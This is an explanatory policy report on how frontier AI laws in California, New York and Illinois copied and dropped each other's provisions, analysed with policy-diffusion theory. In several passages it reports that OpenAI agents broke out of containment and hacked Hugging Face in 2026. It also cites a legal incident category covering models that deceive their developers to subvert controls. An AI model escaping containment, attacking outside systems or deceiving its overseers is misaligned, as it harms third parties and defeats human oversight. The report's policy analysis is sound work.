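# Why transparency rules for AI spread across jurisdictions faster than substantive safety rules

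## What separates a transparency rule from a substantive safety rule?

AI transparency rules are laws that require companies to publish, label or report information about their AI systems. Since 2025 they have spread between governments, while most proposals to license, limit or stop powerful systems have failed or stalled. California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws within ten months that make the largest developers publish their plans for avoiding catastrophe. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill a year before the first of these laws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of AI rules and commitments in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It also found that the most burdensome state bills failed, while the modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law. The obvious explanation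 is that disclosure costs less than control, but whether that is right depends on what counts as disclosure, whose costs matter and how one measures the speed at which a law spreads.

### Terms and thresholds

A transparency rule legally requires a company to disclose information by publishing, labelling, notifying or reporting, but leaves the regulated conduct itself up to the company. A substantive rule legally requires or prohibits specific conduct, for example by mandating a safeguard, requiring a licence or imposing a ban. Capability controls are substantive rules that limit which AI systems anyone may build, release or use, based on what the systems can do. One example is the export control directive of 12 June 2026, with which the US government blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

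Policy diffusion happens when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Similarity between two laws is weak evidence of diffusion, because the same companies may have lobbied both legislatures and the same experts may have advised them.

Many of these laws cover only frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators use the amount of arithmetic in training as a proxy. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters as the model processes data, and each adjustment takes additions and multiplications. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The figure in the laws is the total number of these operations, not the number per second.

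A common rule of thumb for the total computation needed to train a model is 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do this, and 10,000 of them at full speed would take just under four months.

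California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. The European Union set the threshold for its most demanding duties ten times lower, at 10²⁵. By May 2026, the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates CSIS cites, had estimated that three models were above California's threshold and around fifteen were between the two.

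California's expert working group thought training computation might be the "most attractive option" for deciding whom to cover, according to a law-firm note in the Open Legal Blog Archive. A developer can estimate it before training begins. But an efficient model can be dangerous and still fall below the computation threshold, so the EU's AI Office may also designate smaller models by name.

### Five classes of rule

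One way to order AI rules is by how much of a decision they take away from the company.

The least intrusive class of rules requires a company to publish, label or notify. Under SB 53, anyone who deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report with its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can meet this duty and still release a model whose assessments had alarming results.

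Requiring developers to report to a government goes further than requiring them to publish on a website, because a government has powers that the website's readers lack. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn very little from them.

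Independent audits fall between transparency rules and substantive safety rules. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year and show that auditor unredacted documents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The company loses control over what the auditor finds, but the law still sets no level of safety that a model must reach.

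A rule is clearly substantive when the law itself tells companies how to act. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate risks and to maintain cybersecurity, whether or not they promised to. But the wording is broad, and CSIS notes that the specific measures are in a code of practice that companies may choose to sign, so they keep a good deal of discretion.

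The strictest rules ban an activity or require a company to get permission for it. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says this version would have barred some model releases. The test was whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer would have applied that test itself and faced penalties later if it judged wrongly. Under a licence, it would have to wait for an official's approval first. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

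A single statute can contain several of these classes of rule, so it is usually safer to classify individual provisions than whole laws. SB 53, for example, also forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. That is a conduct duty, but it regulates how companies treat their employees rather than the models themselves.

### When a company's own plan binds it

The safety framework requirement at the centre of the American frontier laws is the hardest provision to classify. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. SB 53 requires more than publication of this plan, since a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation,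 according to the codified text at Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

The statute lists ten matters that the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the use of outside assessors. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the legislature did not require any particular approach.

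Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model capable of helping novices make a biological weapon until two named safeguards have passed testing. If it releases such a model with one safeguard untested, the attorney general can sue. A competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" in its framework could release an identical model with the same safeguard untested and break no promise. The legal result differs because each company wrote its own standard.

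On balance this is still a transparency rule, since the law itself prescribes no safety conduct, though it can bind conduct. CSIS gives the frontier laws a slightly stronger reading, listing risk assessment and risk mitigation among the obligations common to all nine frameworks it compared. That reading is partly right, because a developer has to implement its plan, and a plan that ignored mitigation altogether would not comply. But the developer still chooses how much to mitigate and at what level of danger.

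It is uncertain how much the duty constrains developers. They may change their frameworks if they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that fears the penalty also has a reason to promise less in the first place. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and a company that weakens its framework has to do so publicly.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, defends the arrangement as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify what they claim. It treats the level of detail in the frameworks as a choice California still has to make. A regulator would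 push the duty close to a conduct rule if it insisted on specific, testable commitments, but would have little to enforce if it accepted generalities.

### Three kinds of cost

A rule can impose at least three kinds of burden. The political burden is the effort and support a government uses up to enact the rule and keep it. Compliance costs are what companies spend, or give up, to obey it. Enforcement costs are what the state spends to detect and prove a breach.

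California's SB 53 looks inexpensive to comply with for the companies it covers, because, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The next law of the same type costs them even less. Latham & Watkins told developers that already complied with the California and New York laws to expect no significant new spending on the Illinois law for more than a year. A rule that delays or blocks a release costs far more, because the company loses revenue from the model as well as paying its compliance staff.

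SB 53 met political opposition even though the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach". Its signing ended a lobbying battle that had lasted years, and the law immediately became a leading target in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By July 2026 it had brought no case against California's or New York's frontier law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but legislators elsewhere who were thinking of copying those laws had to consider the possibility of a lawsuit.

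Even within one statute, some requirements are harder to enforce than others. Anyone can check in minutes whether a company has posted its framework on its website. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and to show that a company broke its framework, the office may need internal test results and testimony from people who saw the release decision. Illinois shifts part of this burden to large developers, who will pay for their own audits and pay the state fees to cover administration.

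Substantive rules also vary in how much they cost companies and how hard they are to enforce. A flat ban on releasing a certain type of model could cost companies a lot and still be fairly easy to police, since a public release is visible. New York's original test of unreasonable risk would have been harder to enforce, because the state would have had to prove how dangerous a model was. So the claim that less burdensome rules spread more easily is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of burden. If compliance costs matter most, each new copy of a law should meet less resistance than the last. If the political burden matters most, a hostile federal government could stop the spread of a law that costs companies almost nothing to obey.

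### What "faster" can mean

The simplest measure of speed is the time until the next jurisdiction adopts a similar rule. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act roughly three months later, in December, and Illinois followed roughly seven months after that, in July 2026. The choice of date can change the result, because New York's legislature passed its first version in June 2025, before SB 53 became law.

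Another way to measure spread is to count adopters after a fixed time. One year after SB 53's signing, two of the other 49 states, about 4 percent, had enacted comprehensive frontier laws. That is a crude estimate of the adoption hazard, the chance that a jurisdiction without a policy adopts it in a given period. By this measure, even the successful laws have spread slowly across the country.

Neither measure shows how much of the original law an adopter copied. Measuring that requires the share of the original provisions that appear in the new law. In the bill text that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage, the last four items on the list of framework contents match California's word for word. Connecticut borrowed California's whistleblower protections, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, but not the rest of the template. A tally of adopters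 would count the two states alike. New York left whistleblower protections out of its final act.

All three measures need a first adopter. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 gave other states no enacted version to copy. It could still influence later bills, but its failure is evidence about how hard it is to enact strict rules at all, not about how fast they spread once a government has adopted them.

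The stage a law has reached also matters. A law is enacted when the bill becomes law, applies once its duties bind companies, and is enforced when authorities act on breaches. The dates for the three American frontier laws are far apart, according to Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini.

| Law | Enacted | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |
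| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

In early December 2026, then, a count of enacted laws gives three and a count of laws in application gives one.

A law can apply to an AI developer and still not require it to report that its system broke into another company's computers. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates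 materially increased catastrophic risk.

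## Why do some laws spread faster than others?

New York enacted the RAISE Act before California's SB 53 applied to any developer, so New York cannot have been copying a law that had already proved successful. It may have copied California for some other reason or acted largely on its own, since the first version of the RAISE Act predates SB 53.

Political scientists have studied sequences like this since the 1960s, mostly in the American states, where fifty legislatures face similar problems under one constitution. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026) reviews 25 years of this work published in one journal and lists four main ways one government's choice affects another's: learning, competition, imitation (also called emulation) and coercion.

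### Four ways a law can spread

A model by Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, makes it easier to see how the mechanisms differ. A government has an old policy and is considering a new one. Each policy has a payoff U, which combines the votes it brings with how close it comes to what the government itself wants. Each also has an effectiveness between 0 and 1, the degree to which it delivers the intended result. Call this m for the old policy and n for the new one. An attempt at reform costs C, which includes the search for an alternative and the work of administering it, and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the old policy stays. Reform is worth attempting when

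p·n·U(new) + (1 − p)·m·U(old) − C > m·U(old),

which simplifies to

n·U(new) − m·U(old) > C / p.

The left side is how much better the new policy looks than the status quo. The right side is the threshold this improvement must exceed, which rises steeply when passage is unlikely. Suppose C is 0.02 on the payoff scale. The threshold is then 0.025 for a bill with an 80% chance of passing and 0.2 for a bill with a 10% chance. Lobbying that lowers the odds of passage can therefore stop a bill that would cost the state almost nothing to run. A template from another state lowers C, but even if it halves C for the unlikely bill, that bill's threshold is still four times the likely bill's.

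Learning changes a government's beliefs about m and n, as officials see what has worked elsewhere. This should favour rules whose results show early. A disclosure law produces documents within months, although it may take much longer to find out whether they make anyone safer. When a safeguard prevents a rare catastrophe, there is nothing to observe. Legislators can also learn about politics. When Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, other states saw what kind of bill could survive the lobbying. In Braun and Gilardi's model, a government that learns a policy works well may still keep a less effective one because it brings more political benefit.

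Competition works through the effects of one government's policy on another. If one government cuts corporate tax to attract investment, its neighbours' higher taxes raise less money. For AI, a government that limits releases may fear that companies will invest elsewhere or withhold products, while a duty to publish a document gives them little reason to do either. Competition should therefore slow substantive rules more than transparency rules. But Matthews and Boehmke also describe a theory by the political scientist Julianna Pacheco, in which states compete over policies with clear costs and free-ride on policies whose benefits spill over. The benefits of publication spill over in this way, since anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework published under California law. A second state therefore gains little by requiring the same publication, and more by requiring incident reports to its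 own officials.

Laws also spread through cooperation, when governments benefit from having compatible rules, as they do with accounting standards. A company that must report to several states would rather use one set of definitions, so its lobbyists may support copying an existing law over writing a new one.

Emulation means copying a policy for reasons that do not depend on its results. A government may copy because its officials have come to share a view of good practice with others in their professional networks, or because it gains legitimacy by doing what respectable governments do. Braun and Gilardi's example from business is ISO 9000, a quality certificate that spread widely despite its doubtful effect on efficiency. Transparency rules suit a government that wants to be seen acting without fighting industry. Emulation could spread bans just as easily if bans became respectable.

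Coercion means that a powerful government or international body rewards or penalizes other governments for their choice of laws. Turkey abolished the death penalty soon after the EU accepted it as a candidate for membership. A country that adopts EU law in order to join has little freedom to accept the disclosure duties without the prohibitions, so coercion should spread strict and mild rules together. Coercion can also discourage adoption. A federal threat to sue makes a state's AI law less attractive, whether strict or mild.

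There is good evidence that these mechanisms exist and can spread substantive rules too. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) examined three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found signs of all four mechanisms.

It is much harder to tell which mechanism caused a particular law to spread. A map of adopters, for example, is poor evidence that governments learned from one another. In *Problems (and Solutions) in the Measurement of Policy Diffusion Mechanisms*, Maggetti and Gilardi coded 114 empirical articles by what the researchers measured and which mechanism they claimed to have found. They scored each combination of measures from 0 to 1, where 1 means that researchers who used it always took it as evidence of learning. A group of nine cases that relied only on whether nearby governments had adopted the policy scored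 0.43, while a group of seven that measured whether the policy had succeeded elsewhere scored 1.

### When companies spread the rule themselves

A law can change conduct abroad without any foreign government copying it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012 because companies so often apply EU rules worldwide. She gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must govern something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, rather than something mobile like investment capital. Finally, the company's product or conduct must be indivisible, meaning that varying it by market is impossible or costs more than following the strictest rule everywhere.

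Indivisibility matters most here because it can reverse the expected pattern, in which rules that are cheap to comply with spread more easily than expensive ones. Software can switch labels on by location, so a company can often label AI-generated images only for users in Europe. Training a separate model for Europe is harder. A duty about training data, or about testing before the training run ends, could therefore change a model used worldwide, even though complying costs far more than adding a label. A company that faces several such duties has reason to build to the strictest.

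With limits on release or access, however, a company can launch a model in one country and hold it back in another. The US directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models assumed that the company could separate its users by citizenship. Whether a substantive AI rule produces a Brussels effect therefore depends on which stage of a model's life cycle it governs.

Bradford distinguishes this company-led spread from a second step, in which foreign governments enact similar rules. Companies that already bear the cost of the EU standard may lobby for it in their home countries so that domestic rivals bear it too. But a government whose citizens already benefit from the standard may see no need to legislate. A count of laws could then show almost no spread for a rule that companies follow everywhere.

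### Features of the policy itself

Some policies seem to spread more easily than others, whichever mechanism is at work. Policy attributes are features of a policy itself, such as its cost or complexity, that affect how readily governments adopt it. The usual list comes from Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas and products catch on. Open University teaching material summarizes his five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits adopters' experience, values and existing technology. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is whether people can test it before they commit, and observability is how easily others can see the results.

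Only some of these attributes favour transparency rules. SB 53 was compatible with what large developers already claimed to do. It is also fairly easy to try out, because a legislature can amend a disclosure list the next year, whereas a company cannot recover revenue lost to a mistaken ban. But SB 53 is a complicated law, while a ban on a single practice may fit in a paragraph. A substantive rule may also have a greater relative advantage if legislators believe that disclosure alone will not prevent much harm.

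Makse and Volden (2011), in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, applied Rogers's list to 27 criminal justice policies in the US states between 1973 and 2002. They found that attributes including relative advantage, complexity and compatibility affected how likely states were to adopt a policy, how much they learned from one another, and whether adoption followed a geographical pattern.

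This is probably the most direct support for the idea that a law's content affects how fast it spreads, but the test is limited. A policy's complexity is much the same in every state, so there are only 27 policies to compare, no matter how many years of state records the analysis includes. All 27 concern criminal justice, and such laws mostly direct police, courts and offenders. They rarely threaten the revenue of an industry wealthy enough to pay for lobbyists in every state capital.

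Sean Nicholson-Crotty, another political scientist, argued in 2009 that complexity matters most in combination with salience, the amount of public attention an issue receives. When an issue is salient and the policy is simple, legislators can win credit with voters by adopting it at once. When the policy is complex, they have more reason to wait and see how it works elsewhere. Mallinson (2016), in *Building a Better Speed Trap*, reproduced this pattern with a new measure of adoption speed and found that federal incentives made policies spread faster. Menon and Mallinson (2022), in *Policy Diffusion Speed*, again found that complexity made the effect of salience more negative. The size of this effect varied widely among the collections of policies they pooled, so applying a number from this work to AI would be unwise.

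Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared 81 policies and concluded that simple ones with broad appeal, such as child welfare laws, spread faster than complex and costly regulation. He expected professional licensing requirements to spread slowly because the affected profession resists them while the public hardly notices. Licensing of AI developers would face a similar imbalance as long as most voters paid it little attention.

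None of these tests isolates strictness, which separates substantive rules from transparency rules. *Policy Composition and Adoption Duration* comes closer. In its sample of 168 oil and gas policies in 15 US state legislatures, more stringent policies took longer to pass. This result concerns delay within a legislature, and a policy that passes slowly in one state could still reach the next quickly. But if strict bills take longer everywhere, they will usually spread more slowly too.

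### The adoption hazard, in symbols

Researchers usually estimate these effects with a discrete-time event history model, in which each row of data is one state in one year. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) explain in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that a state stays in the "risk set" as long as it could still adopt the policy. Once it adopts, it drops out of the data.

Let h be the adoption hazard, here the probability that state i adopts policy q in year t if it has not done so already. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so researchers model the logarithm of the odds, h / (1 − h), which can take any value. A general version is

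log[h / (1 − h)] = a(t) + g·Z(q) + d·X(i,t) + b·S(i,q,t).

The baseline a(t) lets the odds change over time for all states and policies alike. Z(q) represents the policy's attributes, such as its strictness, and g is their effect. X(i,t) represents the state's circumstances that year, such as income or public opinion, and d is their effect. S(i,q,t) measures how far similar states have already adopted the policy, and b is the strength of that association. Whether a law is diffusing at all depends mainly on b, while the claim that transparency rules spread faster than substantive ones is about g.

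Suppose that two policies have constant hazards of 10% and 2% a year, and that none of the 50 states has adopted either. After ten years, the probability that a state still lacks the faster policy is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the probability that it lacks the slower one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. About 33 states would then have adopted the faster policy and 9 the slower one. The hazards differ by a factor of five, but the numbers of adopters differ by a factor of less than four. After 30 years the totals would be about 48 and 23, a smaller ratio, because few states would be left to adopt the faster policy. Hazards are rarely constant in practice, since each adoption may make the next one more likely.

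### Party has overtaken geography

In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) estimated a model of this type on 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each state, they measured whether adoption was unusually common among the nearest third of states, on a scale from −1 to 1. They built similar scales for demographic and economic similarity, the Republican share of the presidential vote and party control of state government, so they could compare the coefficients directly.

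Geography mattered about as much in the 2010s (coefficient 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36), while the coefficient for similar vote shares rose from 0.10 to 0.48. For states where one party held the governorship and both houses, adoption by states under the same party had become the strongest predictor, at 0.64. Raising that last measure from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9, which would increase the typical yearly probability in recent data from 5% to about 9%.

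DellaVigna and Kim also simulated the path of a policy that starts in California. The policy spread through the West when they used coefficients from the 1990s. With those from the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the politically similar Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. Frontier AI laws so far fit the newer pattern. Democrats held the governorship and both houses in California, New York and Illinois when those states enacted their laws.

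The results of their case study of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, are hard to explain by cost alone. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. States could expand coverage for almost nothing, and Republican states had more residents who would have benefited, but adoption still followed party lines. Adoption of an AI transparency law that costs companies little could also split along party lines if one party came to see the law as the other's project.

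As DellaVigna and Kim stress, these results describe associations and cannot prove that one state influenced another. The model can show which states follow which, but not whether strict policies have fewer followers, because it gives each policy its own baseline for each decade. That baseline absorbs everything about the policy that is the same in every state.

### What can mislead a count of adopters

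Several governments may respond to the same event without paying attention to one another. Braun and Gilardi call the result "spurious diffusion". Boushey uses a comparison from epidemiology, in which people can fall ill because they infect each other or because they drank from the same well. In a model of contagion, the number of new adopters depends on how many states have adopted and how many remain, so the total follows an S-shaped curve with a slow start. After a common shock, adoption is fastest at first and then slows. The two curves may be distinguishable with dozens of adopters, but three frontier laws are too few, especially when the same experts may have helped draft several of them. Matthews and Boehmke accept a claim of diffusion only if influence can be demonstrated, and 30 of the 79 articles they classified included no measure of it.

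A second difficulty is that researchers tend to study policies that succeeded. Mallinson and Jansa mention the Health Care Compact, a proposal to hand health policy to participating states, which only four conservative states had joined when researchers examined it. DellaVigna and Kim left policies with fewer than five adopters out of their hazard estimates. If strict AI bills usually fail before any state enacts them, the few that become law will be unusually acceptable, and studying their spread will understate how much strictness hinders adoption.

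AI laws are also very new, and findings about how a law spreads can change as more jurisdictions adopt it. William and Frances Berry's 1990 study of state lotteries covered 27 adoptions, and the total had reached 44 by 2013. In 2018, Mallinson and a co-author found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they extended the data.

The same caution applies to SB 53, which two of the other 49 states had followed after a year. If each state independently had a 2% chance of following it in a given year, two or more would still do so in about a quarter of years. If the chance were 10%, two or fewer would do so in about one year in eight. We therefore cannot tell from the first year whether the law is spreading quickly or slowly.

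Finally, most datasets record adoption as a yes or a no, so if a jurisdiction copies a strict law's disclosure duties but drops its ban, the strict law still counts as having spread. DellaVigna and Kim's main source also leaves out repeals, on the grounds that they are rare. Comparing individual provisions helps most when one statute contains both transparency and substantive rules, because the same legislators, under the same party and in the same year, chose which to keep.

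### Predictions for AI law

If compliance cost is the main obstacle, a statute's cheap provisions should spread to more jurisdictions than its expensive ones. A publication duty should spread further than an annual audit by an outside firm, and both should spread further than a power to block a release. This explanation is weaker if later legislatures copy the audit about as often as the publication duty, or if companies fight the fifth copy of a disclosure law as hard as the first.

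If party matters more, Republican-controlled states should be slow to adopt even frontier laws that impose very little burden, and Democratic states should be open to some substantive ones. If Republican states adopted frontier transparency laws at about the same rate as Democratic states, that would be evidence against this explanation.

If salience and simplicity determine how fast a law spreads, a short ban on one widely hated use of AI should spread faster than a long disclosure statute that few voters have heard of. That would be a serious exception to the pattern in this report's title, since the ban is a substantive rule. If such bans still spread more slowly, their strictness is probably the reason.

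The Brussels effect predicts that companies will follow EU duties on training and testing worldwide, but confine labels and access limits to Europe where that is cheap. Researchers have to decide which duties can be limited to Europe before looking at what companies did, or the theory can explain any outcome. The theory would fail if companies routinely built separate models for Europe while showing European labels to everyone.

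The text of new laws can help show whether legislators are learning from California's experience or emulating its law. The Hugging Face hack fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, so legislators who are learning from that experience would likely define a reportable incident more broadly. If they copy California's definition unchanged, emulation is the better explanation.

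## Which provisions of frontier AI laws were copied, and which were dropped?

New York replaced its AI safety law within months of signing it, using mostly California's wording, and Illinois then combined clauses from both states' laws. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None of them limits which models a developer may release, although two earlier texts did.

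### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the stricter of those two texts. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, as well as some fine-tuned versions. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the model and every copy under the developer's control. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or comparably grave harm.

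SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to cut off access. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, developers could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation.

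In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope and did not reject binding safety rules. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He criticized the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and for applying strict standards even where a large model performed only basic functions.

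The changes made after the veto do not closely match the objections in Newsom's message. SB 53 kept the computation threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, so it still focuses on the largest developers. According to CSIS, an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report on dangers from smaller developers and propose a response, but legislators dropped the requirement. SB 53 also omitted the shutdown duty and the duties on computing providers, although Newsom had not specifically criticized either. The strictness of the vetoed bill probably mattered more to its fate than the message suggests.

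Three advocacy groups sponsored the lighter replacement, SB 53, so it was not simply an industry draft. The California Legislature's staff analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) in June 2025, after the California veto but before SB 53 became law. Much of this first RAISE Act came from SB 1047. Legislators reused the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and, almost word for word, the list of what counted as an incident. The maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones were 10% and 30% of $100 million, the minimum training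 cost in SB 1047. Legislators dropped the shutdown duty and the duties for computing providers.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers. The legislature finished passing the replacement on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The first version's ban on releasing dangerous models, which the replacement dropped, was therefore law in New York for about three months. Read literally, the first version took effect 90 days after signing, so the ban was in force from 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement.

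The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and inserted a new one. Its definitions and its list of ten topics for the safety framework are nearly identical to California's. Legislators also copied California's finding that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. The replacement dropped the release ban and the requirement to put appropriate safeguards in place, and it cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. It mentions only penalties, while the first version also expressly allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, a court order to act or stop acting.

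Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. But copying California did not weaken every provision. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the first version of the RAISE Act did not require a published report on each new model. It also set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50.

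New York kept its 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days. Unlike California, it also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs in order to operate a frontier model there. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the statute gives officials no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not amount to a licence. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also write rules, including further reporting requirements.

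New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this limit may help the law survive a challenge that it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce.

### How Illinois combined them

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the clearest example of legislators copying individual clauses rather than whole statutes. Its framework duty follows California's wording, under which a developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's law requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them. Illinois also adopted whistleblower protections like California's, which New York had left out. The disclosure statement and the penalties of $1 million and $3 million come from New York's law, but Illinois developers must renew the statement every year instead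 of every two.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a separate bill from February, also proposed a public computing cloud called ILCompute, evidently modeled on the CalCompute project in California's bills. The enacted law does not include the cloud.

SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The same phrase appears in both New York versions and in the Illinois law, but not in SB 53. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but this wording still became law in Illinois, most likely by way of New York. Illinois's audit clause also reuses language from SB 1047, but legislators did not copy the bill's controls.

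Later laws dropped part of the definition of an incident. SB 1047 and the first New York version both included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York then replaced this definition with the narrower one in California's SB 53, which Illinois also copied. The break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, but would have had a better chance of qualifying under the broader definition. Illinois's choice looks more like emulation than learning if its legislators knew about the break-in when they voted, but it is no evidence either way if they voted first.

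All three laws also allow federal rules to substitute for state ones. In California and New York, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois's clause covers the whole act, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a federal regime qualifies only if it also requires independent audits.

The table sets out the main provisions, from the least intrusive class of rule to the most.

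| Class | Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE, first version | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Safety plan that the developer must follow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish | Report on each new model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to government | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
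| Report to government | Regular risk summaries | Yearly | No | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Report to government | Disclosure statement | No | No | No | Every two years | Yearly |
| Audit | Independent compliance audit | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Conduct | Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conduct | Safeguards that meet a legal standard | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
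| Conduct | Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Conduct | Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban or permission | No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Developers may agree a different schedule for the quarterly summaries, which cover risks from their internal use of models.

### Mitigation without a legal standard

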